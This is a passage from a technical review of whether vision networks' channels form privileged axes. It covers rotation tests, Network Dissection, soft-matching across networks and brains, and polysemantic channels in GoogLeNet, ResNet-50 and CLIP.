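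Random rotation mixes the channels together in any code where few channels are active at once. The squared weights of a direction add up to one, so with 256 channels, a random axis gives each channel a squared weight of 1/256 on average, or a weight of about 1/16. Suppose 20 channels are active at some position, each with a value of 10, and one of them detects wheels. On a typical random axis, the wheel channel contributes about 0.6 to the reading, while the other 19 together contribute about 2.7, positive or negative. Even the axis that gives wheels the most weight, out of all 256, will typically have a weight of only about 0.19, so the wheel channel contributes 1.9, which is still less than the interference from the other channels.

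The channels could yield more detectors than a random rotation even if no concept lay on a channel axis. Suppose every concept is an equal mixture of four channels, each with a weight of 0.5. A concept's projection onto any of its four channels is then half the concept's length, while its projection onto the best of the 256 random axes is about a fifth. The channels would probably yield more detectors than the random axes, although a basis aligned with the mixtures would do better than either. Finding out whether such a basis exists requires searching for one, as later studies did.

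A random rotation need not lower the score of a layer that already spreads its concepts over many channels, because it only replaces one mixture with another. The drop in AlexNet's score shows that its concepts were more closely aligned with individual channels than in such a layer.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a theoretical reason why this might happen. They consider a classifier that must recover the hidden variables behind its inputs, and assume that these variables are never negative and are mostly small. If there are exactly as many units as variables, and the units have non-negative outputs and a fixed spread, total activity is lowest when each unit represents one variable.

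A small example shows why mixing requires more activity. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be two independent variables of this kind, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A unit that copies $z_1$ has an average squared activity of 2, the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. A unit that computes $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same standard deviation but a mean of 1.41, so its average squared activity is 3. The opposite mixture, $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, has a mean of zero, but it would often be negative, which the theory rules out.

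In toy experiments, Zhou and Klindt found that units lined up with single variables only when the variables were sparse and the output passed through a ReLU. With a linear output, or with variables spread over a sphere, the networks recovered the same information but mixed it across units. These results agree with the rotation test, but the theorem applies only when the number of units equals the number of variables, and nobody knows how many variables lie behind a photograph.

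*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that units in trained vision networks scored lower on an interpretability index the more they tended to be active together with the rest of the population. A random axis combines all the channels, so a strong activation along it should rarely reflect only one of them.

### What it takes to count as a detector

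Whether an IoU of 0.04 is low depends on how much of the dataset the concept covers. The table shows values for a channel whose mask is assumed to cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels being compared.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Share of the mask that must fall on the concept | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 19% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.05 |
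| 20% | Cannot pass | 0.025 |

A channel can pass for a concept that covers 2 per cent of the pixels even if four-fifths of its mask falls on something else. That is still far better than chance, since a randomly placed mask would have an IoU of about 0.004. For a rare concept, 95 per cent of the mask can fall elsewhere. No channel can pass for a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, because the mask is too small. The best detectors score well above the minimum, including some channels in ResNet and DenseNet that exceed 0.25 for buses and aeroplanes.

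The activation threshold influences which labels a channel gets. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of values above the threshold from 0.25 to 4 per cent. With looser thresholds, more channels matched colours and textures. One channel responded to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose threshold "brown" was the best label for both. The researchers chose 0.5 per cent because it brings out specific concepts, and report that changing the IoU cut-off alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The cut-off can still affect how large the fall under rotation appears, because an axis whose IoU drops from 0.05 to 0.03 is no longer counted. An 80 per cent fall in detectors therefore need not mean that the average match is 80 per cent worse.

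Keeping only the top label also hides any other concepts a channel responds to. A channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers would count as one detector, just like a channel that responds only to clocks. A layer could therefore have many unique detectors even if most of its channels were polysemantic. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes how to avoid this by labeling channels with logical combinations such as "clock or cauliflower". The search starts with the single concepts that have the highest IoU, combines each with every other concept, keeps the best results and repeats. Longer labels can describe a channel more fully, but using them means giving up the idea that each channel has one simple meaning.

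The vocabulary has gaps as well. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a channel that detects the corner of a room, which Broden does not label. A channel for the legs of wooden stools would also score poorly, because its mask would cover only a small part of each area labelled "chair". The method also can't recognise a concept that several channels represent jointly. Any of these limits could lower a rotated axis's score as well as a channel's, so they don't by themselves explain the fall after rotation.

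IoU can also miss a concept that strongly activates a channel. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a unit in a ResNet18 trained on scenes for which the concept "ocean" had an IoU of zero, even though ocean images were among the nine that activated the unit most. The paper compares IoU with AUC, the probability that a random image containing the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. The two measures generally gave high scores to the same concepts, but their scores for a particular concept could differ sharply.

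### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked their automatic labels against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained on scenes. They took short descriptions that people had written for each unit in an earlier study, and kept the units whose descriptions raters agreed were accurate. For each of these units, they showed raters 15 of the image patches that activated it most, with either the human description or the automatic label, and asked whether the phrase described most of the patches.

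| Layer | Units with an agreed description | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did best in conv5, the layer used for the rotation test. Even there, people accepted the labels for only 71 per cent of 194 units, or about 138, which is just over half of the layer. Acceptance ranged from 39 per cent for textures to 86 per cent for scenes. Some disagreements were as much about wording as substance. For instance, the algorithm labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk", while people described it as "horizontal lines".

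These ratings support the labels less than they seem to, because the raters saw only the patches that activated each unit most. A label can fit all 15 patches and still describe the unit's other responses poorly. The raters also judged only the original channels, so their ratings don't show whether people would have found the rotated axes harder to describe.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used a large human study to compare five methods for explaining units in vision networks. Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted combination of concepts, did best by a sizeable margin. This suggests that even a good single label often leaves out part of what a unit responds to.

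### How selective the detectors are

Calling a channel a "bus detector" suggests that it responds to most buses and to little else. Gale and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They measured each unit's hit rate, the share of images of the object that activate it, and its false-alarm rate, the share of other images that do. They compared these rates with other selectivity measures, including Network Dissection, on a large set of units in AlexNet.

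The results differed greatly between measures. Even the most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. Gale and colleagues found the same weaknesses in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet units that earlier work had described as object detectors.

A made-up example shows how such a unit can look convincing. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show buses, and a unit responds to 30 of those and to 1 per cent of the rest. That 1 per cent is about 500 images, so only about 6 per cent of the images that activate the unit show a bus. If the buses produce the strongest responses, the top nine images will still all show buses.

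The tests by Gale and colleagues are harsher than Network Dissection in one respect, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label. If a unit responds to a bus in the background of a street scene and the label names something else, the response counts as a false alarm. Under Network Dissection, the unit would get credit for marking the right pixels, but the cut-off also accepts units that mostly mark the wrong ones. The two findings are compatible, because a layer full of unreliable detectors can still match concepts far better than random mixtures of the same channels.

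Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues more broadly that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing it also changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Network Dissection measures only the first condition. Freiesleben concludes that the evidence for concepts in single units is very weak, because the units often match their supposed concepts only loosely and do not play the corresponding role. The rotation test can't answer the objection about role, because the rotated and unrotated networks compute the same function.

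### Rotation in later networks

Godfrey and colleagues compared newer networks and found that random rotation lowered the score only in the one that kept its ReLU after each residual sum, so the AlexNet finding doesn't hold for every network. This result also answers the possible objection that random rotation lowers the score whatever the layer contains. They tested only random rotations, so the comparison doesn't show whether the newer networks have some other, better basis.

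*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) examines a similar question in language models with a different measure. It tests whether a single unit carries more information about a target property than a random direction does. The units had an advantage even in the residual stream, the running sum that connects a transformer's blocks, where no activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Before training, the advantage was close to zero. Citing work by Khosla and colleagues, the paper also reports that the units of convolutional networks come much closer to the best possible alignment than those of language models. It adds, however, that an axis can be privileged without having a single meaning, since a unit may carry more information than a random direction about several unrelated properties.

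## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same channels

Network Dissection can match channels only to concepts that someone has labelled. Comparing two networks avoids this limit. Researchers can show both networks the same photographs and record one value per channel for each photograph. If a channel's values in the first network rise and fall with those of a channel in the second, the two channels respond alike, whether or not anyone can name what they respond to.

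A match between the channels of two networks means little by itself, because some channels will resemble each other by chance and some properties of an image, such as its contrast, affect nearly every channel. Randomly rotating one network's channel axes again provides a baseline. If those axes were arbitrary, they would be one random draw among many, and rotating them would only replace that draw with another. The rotated axes would then match the other network's channels just as well, on average, as the original axes did. If they match worse on average, the original axes were not arbitrary.

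### The soft-matching score

Khosla and Williams designed a score for this test. Let $x_i$ be the list of values that channel $i$ of the first network takes over all the images, after subtracting the mean and scaling the list to length one. Let $y_j$ be the same for channel $j$ of the second network. The product $x_i^\top y_j$ is then the correlation between the two channels. It equals 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The score is

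$$s(X, Y) = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, x_i^\top y_j$$

where $P$ is a table of weights, none of them negative. If the networks have $N_x$ and $N_y$ channels, each row of $P$ must sum to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$, so every channel in a network counts equally. Within those limits, the maximum puts as much weight as possible on highly correlated pairs.

When the two networks have the same number of channels, the best weights pair the channels one to one, and the score is the average correlation between paired channels. Two layers of 256 channels allow more than $10^{500}$ pairings, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all. When the sizes differ, a channel's weight can be split among several channels in the other network, which is why the matching is called "soft".

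In the earlier example, one network had a wheel channel and a fur channel, and another had the rotated axes p and q. If wheels and fur vary independently and by equal amounts, the wheel channel correlates at 0.71 with p, and the fur channel correlates at 0.71 with q. The score is therefore 0.71, although the two networks contain the same information. Rotation lowers the score further when there are more channels. A randomly rotated copy of a layer with 256 uncorrelated channels of equal spread would score below 0.2 against the original.

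Most popular measures of similarity would give a perfect score in both cases, because they ignore rotation by design. Procrustes distance, for instance, first turns one network's cloud of points to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the gap that remains:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q} \lVert X - YQ \rVert$$

Here $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection. If $Q$ can only reorder the channels, the same formula gives a one-to-one matching distance, which soft matching extends to layers of different sizes. Other measures are unchanged by an even wider set of transformations.

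| Measure | Changes of axes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Soft-matching score | Reordering the channels and rescaling each by a positive number |
| Procrustes distance, centred kernel alignment | Any rotation or reflection |
| Canonical correlation, linear regression | Any invertible linear map, with some exceptions for directions of low variance |

The first row lists the same changes that Godfrey and colleagues found could pass through a ReLU. Khosla and Williams point out that the usual defence of rotation-blind measures, that the next layer's weights can absorb any rotation, leaves out the activation function in between.

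A forerunner, *Convergent Learning* by Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), examined whether different networks learn the same representations. Khosla and Williams took from it a method called semi-matching, which pairs each unit in one network with its most similar unit in the other and allows several units to share a partner. Its weakness is that a wide layer can look similar to everything. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each, X's units are uncorrelated with Y's, and network Z has copies of all six. Semi-matching gives X and Y each a score of 1 with Z, although they score 0 with each other. Soft matching gives each of them a score of 0.5 with Z, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in the network it is compared with.

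### Rotating one network of a pair

The effect of rotation is easiest to see in the first layer, where the filters are small pictures. Khosla and Williams displayed the 64 first-layer filters of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, many of which detect edges at particular angles. After they applied a random rotation to the weights, hardly any of the filters looked like edge detectors. Rotating these weights is the same as rotating the layer's values before the ReLU, so the two sets of filters count as the same representation under a rotation-invariant measure.

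For deeper layers, they measured how the soft-matching score between two trained networks changed as they gradually rotated one network's activations, using the same kind of partial rotation as Network Dissection. They made three comparisons:

- Two networks with the same design, ResNet20, learned the same dataset from different random starting weights. The dataset was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
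- A ResNet20 was compared with a VGG16, which has no residual connections.
- One network learned CIFAR-10 and the other learned CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

In the first comparison, the match was significantly better on the original axes than on random ones in both an early and a late convolutional layer, and it declined gradually as the rotation grew. The other two comparisons showed the same trend, so the agreement does not depend on a shared architecture or a shared list of classes. It may still depend on the images, because both datasets consist of tiny photographs of everyday objects, and their common statistics might make certain channels more likely whatever the classes are.

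A declining score rules out completely arbitrary axes, but modest agreement is enough to produce one. Khosla and Williams describe the bases as similar, "though obviously not identical". An average also doesn't show how the agreement is distributed, which matters to anyone studying a particular channel. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the channels have perfect partners and the rest have none, or that every channel has a mediocre partner.

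### Between random axes and the best possible axes

Khosla and colleagues extended the test to brains in a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They compared convolutional networks trained on natural images and sounds with several types of recordings from sensory areas of the brain. The axes agreed better than chance between the brains of different people, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that processed the same sense.

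Their matching procedure resembles semi-matching, but it guards against pairs that correlate by chance. It pairs each target unit with the source unit most strongly correlated with it on one set of images or sounds, then measures that pair's correlation on a different set. Several target units can still share a partner, but this matters less when comparing a layer with a rotated copy of itself, since the two have the same width.

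A random rotation shows how well arbitrary axes would match, but not how well the best axes would. Searching for the rotation of the source that best matches the target gives that maximum. If the original axes score close to it, the two systems' axes are aligned nearly as well as their geometry allows. If the original axes score only slightly above random ones, most of the shared structure lies along other directions.

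Convolutional networks and sensory areas of the brain are near the top of this range, and language models are near the bottom. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* applied the procedure to 12 language models, using their responses to 627 sentences. When it compared one small model with each of the others, the average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes scored higher than the random ones for every pair of models, but the best rotation scored far higher than both. These measurements come from the residual stream, so they provide little evidence about the units inside a model's blocks.

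In convolutional networks, the original channels are a good place to look for what two networks have in common. Comparing them with the best rotation is a demanding test, because the search tunes that rotation to a particular target.

### What the shared axes might be good for

Khosla and colleagues report that the privileged axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to the neurons that read them, and that they improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The wheel and fur example shows how the first two benefits could arise. A tyre activates one of the original channels but both of the rotated axes. A later unit that uses the wheel signal therefore needs one connection to the original channels but two to the rotated axes. After a random rotation of 256 channels, it would generally need connections to all 256.

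These savings matter to a brain, which has to grow and fuel its connections, but they explain less convincingly why convolutional networks have such axes. A filter in a standard convolutional layer has a weight for every channel below it, and using fewer of them does not reduce the computation. The most common penalty on large weights doesn't favor using fewer connections either, because it adds up the squares of the weights, and rotation leaves that sum unchanged. The benefits may therefore result from the axes rather than explain why training produced them.

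Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested another possible reason in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*: that the axes help the network perform its task. They trained 100 AlexNets and 80 copies of MyrtleCNN, a smaller convolutional network, to classify CIFAR-10 images. Besides the usual objective, each network had a second one that rewarded either a higher or a lower soft-matching score between one of its layers and the corresponding layer of a reference network. Training lasted 20 passes through the data.

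At every layer tested, the networks trained towards the reference were more accurate than those trained away from it, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. Each test compared 20 networks, and the probability that a difference that large would arise by chance was below 1 in 10,000.

This is the closest thing to an experiment on convergence itself, since it varies the degree of agreement and measures the effect on accuracy. Two other explanations could account for the gap. First, a network can lower its soft-matching score by representing different information as well as by rotating its axes, and discarding useful information would reduce accuracy on any axes. Srivastava and colleagues describe the score as sensitive to both the population of units and the individual units. Second, increasing agreement by copying the layers of a network that already classifies well could speed up learning,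 which might matter with only 20 passes through the data.

A cleaner test would hold the geometry fixed and change only the axes. The retraining experiments by Brown and colleagues and by Godfrey and colleagues came closer to this, but they disrupted axes that the earlier layers had already learned to use. The experiments therefore don't show that a network that learned different axes from the start would have performed worse.

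### Similar performance with different channels

Networks with different axes can perform equally well. Brown and colleagues found no unique basis even among WideResNets, which have more channels per layer than ordinary ResNets. The extra width might have made a unique basis more likely, because a network with spare channels could give each useful feature its own channel instead of combining features.

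This result is compatible with the rotation tests. Khosla and Williams tested whether two networks agree more than they would on random axes, while Brown and colleagues tested whether all good networks reach the same axes. Two networks whose channels had an average correlation of 0.5 could easily pass the first test but fail the second.

Brown and colleagues also found a partial cause of the disagreement. When they gave two networks the same first few layers and froze those layers during training, the correlation between the networks' bases rose significantly. Filters combine the channels below them, so small differences near the input can lead later layers to divide up the same information differently. Some of the disagreement in a deep layer may therefore come from differences in earlier layers rather than from any freedom in how the deep layer can perform its own task.

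Their third finding concerns linear mode connectivity, which means that two networks' weights can be blended in any proportion without much loss of accuracy. Researchers had used it as an indirect sign that two networks have similar bases. Brown and colleagues found that wider networks are easier to blend, but not because their bases are more similar. Studies that infer shared channels from successful blending could therefore overstate how similar the channels are.

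### The same features in different mixtures

Two networks could also represent the same features and still have few channels in common. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how much this could lower a matching score. They treat each channel as a weighted sum of underlying features, which are the same for both networks. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the squared weights in each channel add up to one, the correlation between two channels is the sum of the products of their weights:

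$$x_i^\top y_j = \sum_{k} a_{ki}\, b_{kj}$$

Here $a_{ki}$ is the weight of feature $k$ in channel $i$ of the first network, and $b_{kj}$ is its weight in channel $j$ of the second.

Suppose a channel in the first network represents only wheels, while its closest counterpart in the second combines wheels, fur and mud equally. Each feature in the mixture has a weight of $1/\sqrt{3}$, so the correlation is 0.58. With $n$ features, it is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The correlation also falls if both networks combine features but group them differently. If one network combines feature 1 with 2 and feature 3 with 4, while the other combines 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, even the best-matched channels share only one feature, and with equal weights their correlation is 0.5.

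Longon and colleagues tested whether training produces such differences by training pairs of small networks to compress 64 numbers into 8, 16 or 32 units and then reconstruct them. Each number stood for one feature and was zero 90 per cent of the time. The two networks in a pair differed only in their starting weights. They mostly grouped the features they both represented differently. On those features, almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with the most similar unit in the other network.

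They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network, a small network that reconstructs activations from a few active entries in a larger learned dictionary of directions. Soft matching between the dictionary entries gave much higher scores than matching between the original units, at least for networks with 16 or 32 units. The score approached 1 with 32 units, where both networks represented nearly all 64 features. It fell with 8 units, and Longon and colleagues suspect this is because the two networks had few features in common. They used sparse autoencoders with random weights as a baseline to check that the gain did not come simply from having more entries with fewer of them active.

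The study also reports that agreement between the deep layers of image classifiers trained on ImageNet is higher after the same treatment. Low agreement between channels is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned different features.

It is better evidence against relying on channels to find those features. The toy networks applied a ReLU to each unit separately, so their unit axes were privileged in the architectural sense. They also learned the same task from the same kind of data, but they distributed the features among their units in different ways. The matching theorems of Yamins and Nayebi don't rule this out, because they assume a linear map between the two layers, and there is generally no such map between layers that compress 64 features into fewer units in different ways.

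It is less clear whether trained image classifiers resemble these toy networks. Khosla and colleagues found high scores on the original axes, which suggests that convolutional networks mix features less than the toy networks did, or mix them more consistently.

### Shared dimensions that are not channels

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for common structure without requiring it to lie on channels. They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Rotating the activations rotates the principal components and leaves the activations' values along them unchanged, so the components don't depend on where the channel axes are.

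For each component, they used linear regression to predict its value from the activations of each other network in the group. The component's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values. A score near 1 means that nearly every other network contains the same information, possibly spread over hundreds of channels.

They applied this measure to more than 200,000 components from three groups of trained networks, along with a group of untrained ones for comparison:

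| Group | Networks | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | 20 ResNet-18s | 36,596 |
| Different architectures | 19, including convolutional networks and transformers | 149,743 |
| Different training tasks | 9 ResNet-50s | 43,132 |

The trained groups gave similar results. Most components had universality scores near zero, meaning they were specific to one network. A small minority had high scores, and these also matched human brain responses best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its measured similarity to the brain. Untrained networks also had components in common, but those matched the brain much less well.

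The large number of idiosyncratic components doesn't necessarily contradict the agreement between channels. The count gives every component equal weight, however little the activations vary along it. But each channel is a mixture of all the components, and the few with the most variance can dominate it. Two networks could therefore have well-matched channels even if most of their components had no counterpart.

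Random axes can score well in a matching test if both networks share a few strong dimensions, because almost any axis will pick up some of them. The drop in score after rotation, rather than the score itself, therefore measures how closely the two networks' axes match.

Chen and Bonner's procedure depends partly on the choice of channel axes, because it reduces each channel's map to its highest value before finding the components. They also obtained consistent patterns when they replaced regression with one-to-one matching, so their findings don't depend on combining many channels to make a prediction. But they matched principal components rather than individual channels, so this check doesn't show whether the universal dimensions lie near particular channels.

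The choice of measure can change the conclusion when networks are compared with the brain. Khosla and Williams compared two convolutional networks and two networks containing transformers with brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. Linear regression ranked the networks similarly in all three visual pathways they examined. Under soft matching, the convolutional networks matched the ventral pathway, which is associated with recognising objects, better than the networks containing transformers did. All four networks also matched this pathway better than the other two pathways. The individual axes therefore carried information that regression had discarded. However, each axis in the brain data was a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons, so the result does not establish that channels match single neurons.

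### Agreement about a channel without a single meaning

Two channels can correlate perfectly and still respond to different things. If cows and grass always appear together in a set of photographs, a cow channel in one network could match a grass channel in another. Only images that separate the two, such as a cow on a beach, would reveal the difference. Varied images reduce this problem, but testing matched pairs on new images helps only if features that appeared together in the original set appear separately in the new one.

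More varied images would not help if both networks had the clock-and-cauliflower channel. If the channel combined the two objects equally, and the objects appeared independently and varied equally, the two copies would have a correlation of 1 with each other but only 0.71 with clocks alone. Rotating either network would reduce the match, so this pair would count as evidence for a convergent basis, as would a pair of pure clock channels.

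Such coincidences might be rare. In the toy networks that Longon and colleagues trained, different starting weights usually produced different groupings of features, which suggests that a channel found in many networks is more likely than most to represent one feature. But the toy features were independent of one another, unlike features in photographs. Two objects with similar outlines or textures might share a channel in every network because the filters in earlier layers respond to both.

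## Channels that respond to several things

Two networks can share a channel whether it responds to one thing or to several. To find out which, someone has to look at images that activate the channel and decide what they have in common. Their conclusion depends on the choice of images, because each of the usual ways of collecting them leaves out some information about what activates the channel.

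### How to examine a single channel

The simplest method, which Szegedy and colleagues used, is to look at the photographs in a large collection that give the channel its highest values. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) write in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that people usually find polysemantic units this way, by noticing that the top images fall into distinct groups. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out that if a unit's top image shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear which part of the picture the unit responds to, and the collection may lack the photographs needed to find out.

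Another method makes an image to order. Starting from random noise, a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the channel's value:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \bigl(a_k(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

Here $a_k(x)$ is the value of channel $k$ for image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural. Without a constraint like this, the result is mostly noise that activates the channel. The method helps distinguish the features that activate the channel from those that merely appear alongside them in photographs. However, it usually produces a single image, which may show only one of the things that activate the channel.

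In *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on this technique, the image for unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When the program made several images at once, with a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved the other way. The unit seems to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon of similar texture and colour. Images made with this reward can also mislead, because it sometimes adds irrelevant details, including eyes.

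Both methods concentrate on the strongest responses. To see the weaker ones, researchers can sample images from the channel's whole range of values and label them by hand. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) did this in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* for a few channels in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. One channel responds to content about part of Africa. Its highest values came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium values, which are much more common, seemed to come mostly from content about people's ethnicity. The top images alone would have given the wrong idea of what usually activates the channel. This method takes a lot of labour. The group labelled more than 1,500 images to study a handful of channels, and the layer has 2,560 channels in the model they concentrated on.

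### One concept in several forms

The clearest examples of multifaceted units come from the output layer of a classifier, where the training labels determine what each unit stands for. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports results for a close variant of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The network's "grocery store" unit responds to scenes with few shapes or colours in common: rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park.

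To bring out the different forms, Nguyen and colleagues grouped the images before synthesising anything:

1. Collect images that activate the unit. For hidden units, they used the top 1,000 of 50,000.
2. Record the network's activation vector for each image.
3. Compress the vectors to two dimensions, keeping similar images close together.
4. Divide the images into clusters.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and start the synthesis from that average instead of from noise.

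In the first two layers, the images for a given channel showed no noticeable differences. From the third layer on, they differed in angle, pose and colour. In later layers they also differed in the number of objects and the type of view, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face versus a pair of ostriches in the distance. Nguyen and colleagues picked these examples by hand and chose the number of clusters themselves, so the study doesn't measure how many forms a typical channel responds to.

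In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how GoogLeNet builds a multifaceted channel. Some channels detect dog heads facing left, others detect those facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other. A later channel combines their outputs and responds to a head facing either way. *Zoom In* calls this "unioning over cases".

Multimodal channels respond to an even wider range of appearances. Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer in the image half of four CLIP models. One channel responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to an image of the word "spider". By comparison, GoogLeNet's general person detector responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text. Another CLIP channel responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

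The rest of CLIP also treats words and objects as partly interchangeable, so the link between them is not just an observer's interpretation. When the group covered a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod", the model classified it as an iPod with 95.5 per cent confidence. This test altered many channels at once, so it provides little evidence about any particular one.

A multimodal channel can respond to things that are only loosely related. The Spider-Man channel also responds to photographs of spiders, and a channel for Donald Trump responds more weakly to Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues compare these channels to topics. Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no channel of their own, and the model represents them with combinations of channels.

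### Several concepts in one channel

The best-known polysemantic channel is unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e. *Feature Visualization* uses varied images to show that it responds to cats, foxes and cars, while Olah and colleagues list cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The synthesised images include a complete cat's head with whiskers, and also the metal and corners of a car. This counts against a possibility that Goh and colleagues considered, that the unit responds to something cats and cars share, since a cat's eyes could resemble headlights.

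The label "grocery store" covers everything that unit responds to. Unit 55 responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and no obvious general term covers both, so it is an exception to the rule of one meaning per channel. The network may still build both kinds of channel in the same way, by combining detectors for separate cases. The channels differ in whether those cases belong together, and observers can disagree about that.

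### When are two things unrelated?

Zhou and colleagues describe two channels in a GoogLeNet trained on Places365 as responding to "concept generalizations". One responds to horses and dogs, and the other to white ellipsoids and jets. Horses and dogs are both four-legged animals, but someone who needs to tell them apart might call the first channel polysemantic. Ellipsoids and jets are unrelated objects, but the second channel could be responding to a single visual feature, a smooth white body.

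Two papers describe the same channel differently. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) say that channel 1506 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 responds to white spots, either on dark circular objects or on birds' wings, and they treat the two as fairly closely related. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the channel as an example of polysemanticity and lists objects rather than a pattern as its meanings: clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

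The table lists these channels and some others. The last column gives a description that might cover everything a channel responds to, though several of these descriptions are guesses.

| Network and layer | Channel | Responds to | Possible common description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, mixed4e | 55 | Cat faces, cat legs, car fronts | None apparent |
| GoogLeNet trained on Places365, 4e | 225 | Horses, dogs | Four-legged animal |
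| GoogLeNet trained on Places365, 4e | 759 | White ellipsoids, jets | Smooth white body |
| GoogLeNet with batch normalisation, 5a | 233 | Dog noses, metal poles, perhaps boats | None apparent |
| ResNet-50, penultimate | 1929 | Lipstick, wild boar | None apparent |
| ResNet-50, penultimate | 1506 | Clock faces, large birds, combination locks | White marks on something dark |
| ResNet-50, penultimate | 696 | Hedge mazes, small terriers | Shaggy texture |

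A single description of what a channel responds to is more convincing if it predicts new cases. If channel 1506 responds to white marks on something dark, for example, it should also respond to dominoes. Nguyen and colleagues found a unit in a fully connected layer that seemed to mix turtles with scuba divers. Its top 15 images also included whales and sharks, so they suggested "something underwater" as a better label. Two methods for tracing which parts of an image activated the unit couldn't show whether it had one abstract meaning or several separate ones.

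Some CLIP channels fall between these possibilities. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which look alike in writing but have little else in common. Goh and colleagues call such channels "conjoined", though they haven't ruled out coincidence. Another responds to the words "terrorism" and "attack" and to "Islam" and "Allah". Calling that a single concept would repeat a prejudice the model learned from its training data.

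Hesse and colleagues identify polysemantic channels by calculation rather than by an observer's judgement. A channel is a candidate if it matters to two classes, meaning that it supplies more than 3 per cent of the layer's contribution to the class score in over three-quarters of each class's training images. For each class, they average each lower-layer channel's contribution to the candidate. They compare the two lists of averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional, and call the channel polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5. The channel for digital clocks and cauliflowers scores 0.47, so a slightly lower cut-off would have excluded it.

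Hesse and colleagues chose these cut-offs by hand. They settled on 0.5 because almost all pairs of classes below it were far apart in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. This reintroduces a human idea of relatedness, based on meaning rather than appearance. A golf ball and an egg are barely related in meaning, but a detector of small white round things would respond to both.

### Splitting a channel by what drives it

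Dreyer and colleagues look for a channel's separate meanings in its inputs. They assume that each feature reaches the channel through its own circuit, a group of connected lower-layer channels. Their method, PURE, works as follows:

1. Find the 100 images that activate channel $k$ most.
2. For each image, calculate the contribution of every channel $i$ in the layer below, $R_i = a_i\,\partial a_k/\partial a_i$. This is the lower channel's value multiplied by the rate at which $a_k$ changes with it.
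3. Sort the images into two groups with similar contributions.
4. Assign any new image to the group whose average contributions are closest to its own.

Each group then counts as a "virtual" channel, and the network itself stays the same.

Using contributions instead of raw values removes the influence of irrelevant objects. Suppose a channel responds to mazes and hairy dogs, and the layer below has channels for hedges, fur and sky. The maze-and-dog channel adds up the hedge and fur values and gives the sky value no weight, so any sky in the image contributes nothing.

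| Image | Values below (hedge, fur, sky) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Maze under a blue sky | 8, 0, 20 | 8, 0, 0 |
| Maze seen from above | 8, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 |
| Hairy dog indoors | 0, 8, 0 | 0, 8, 0 |

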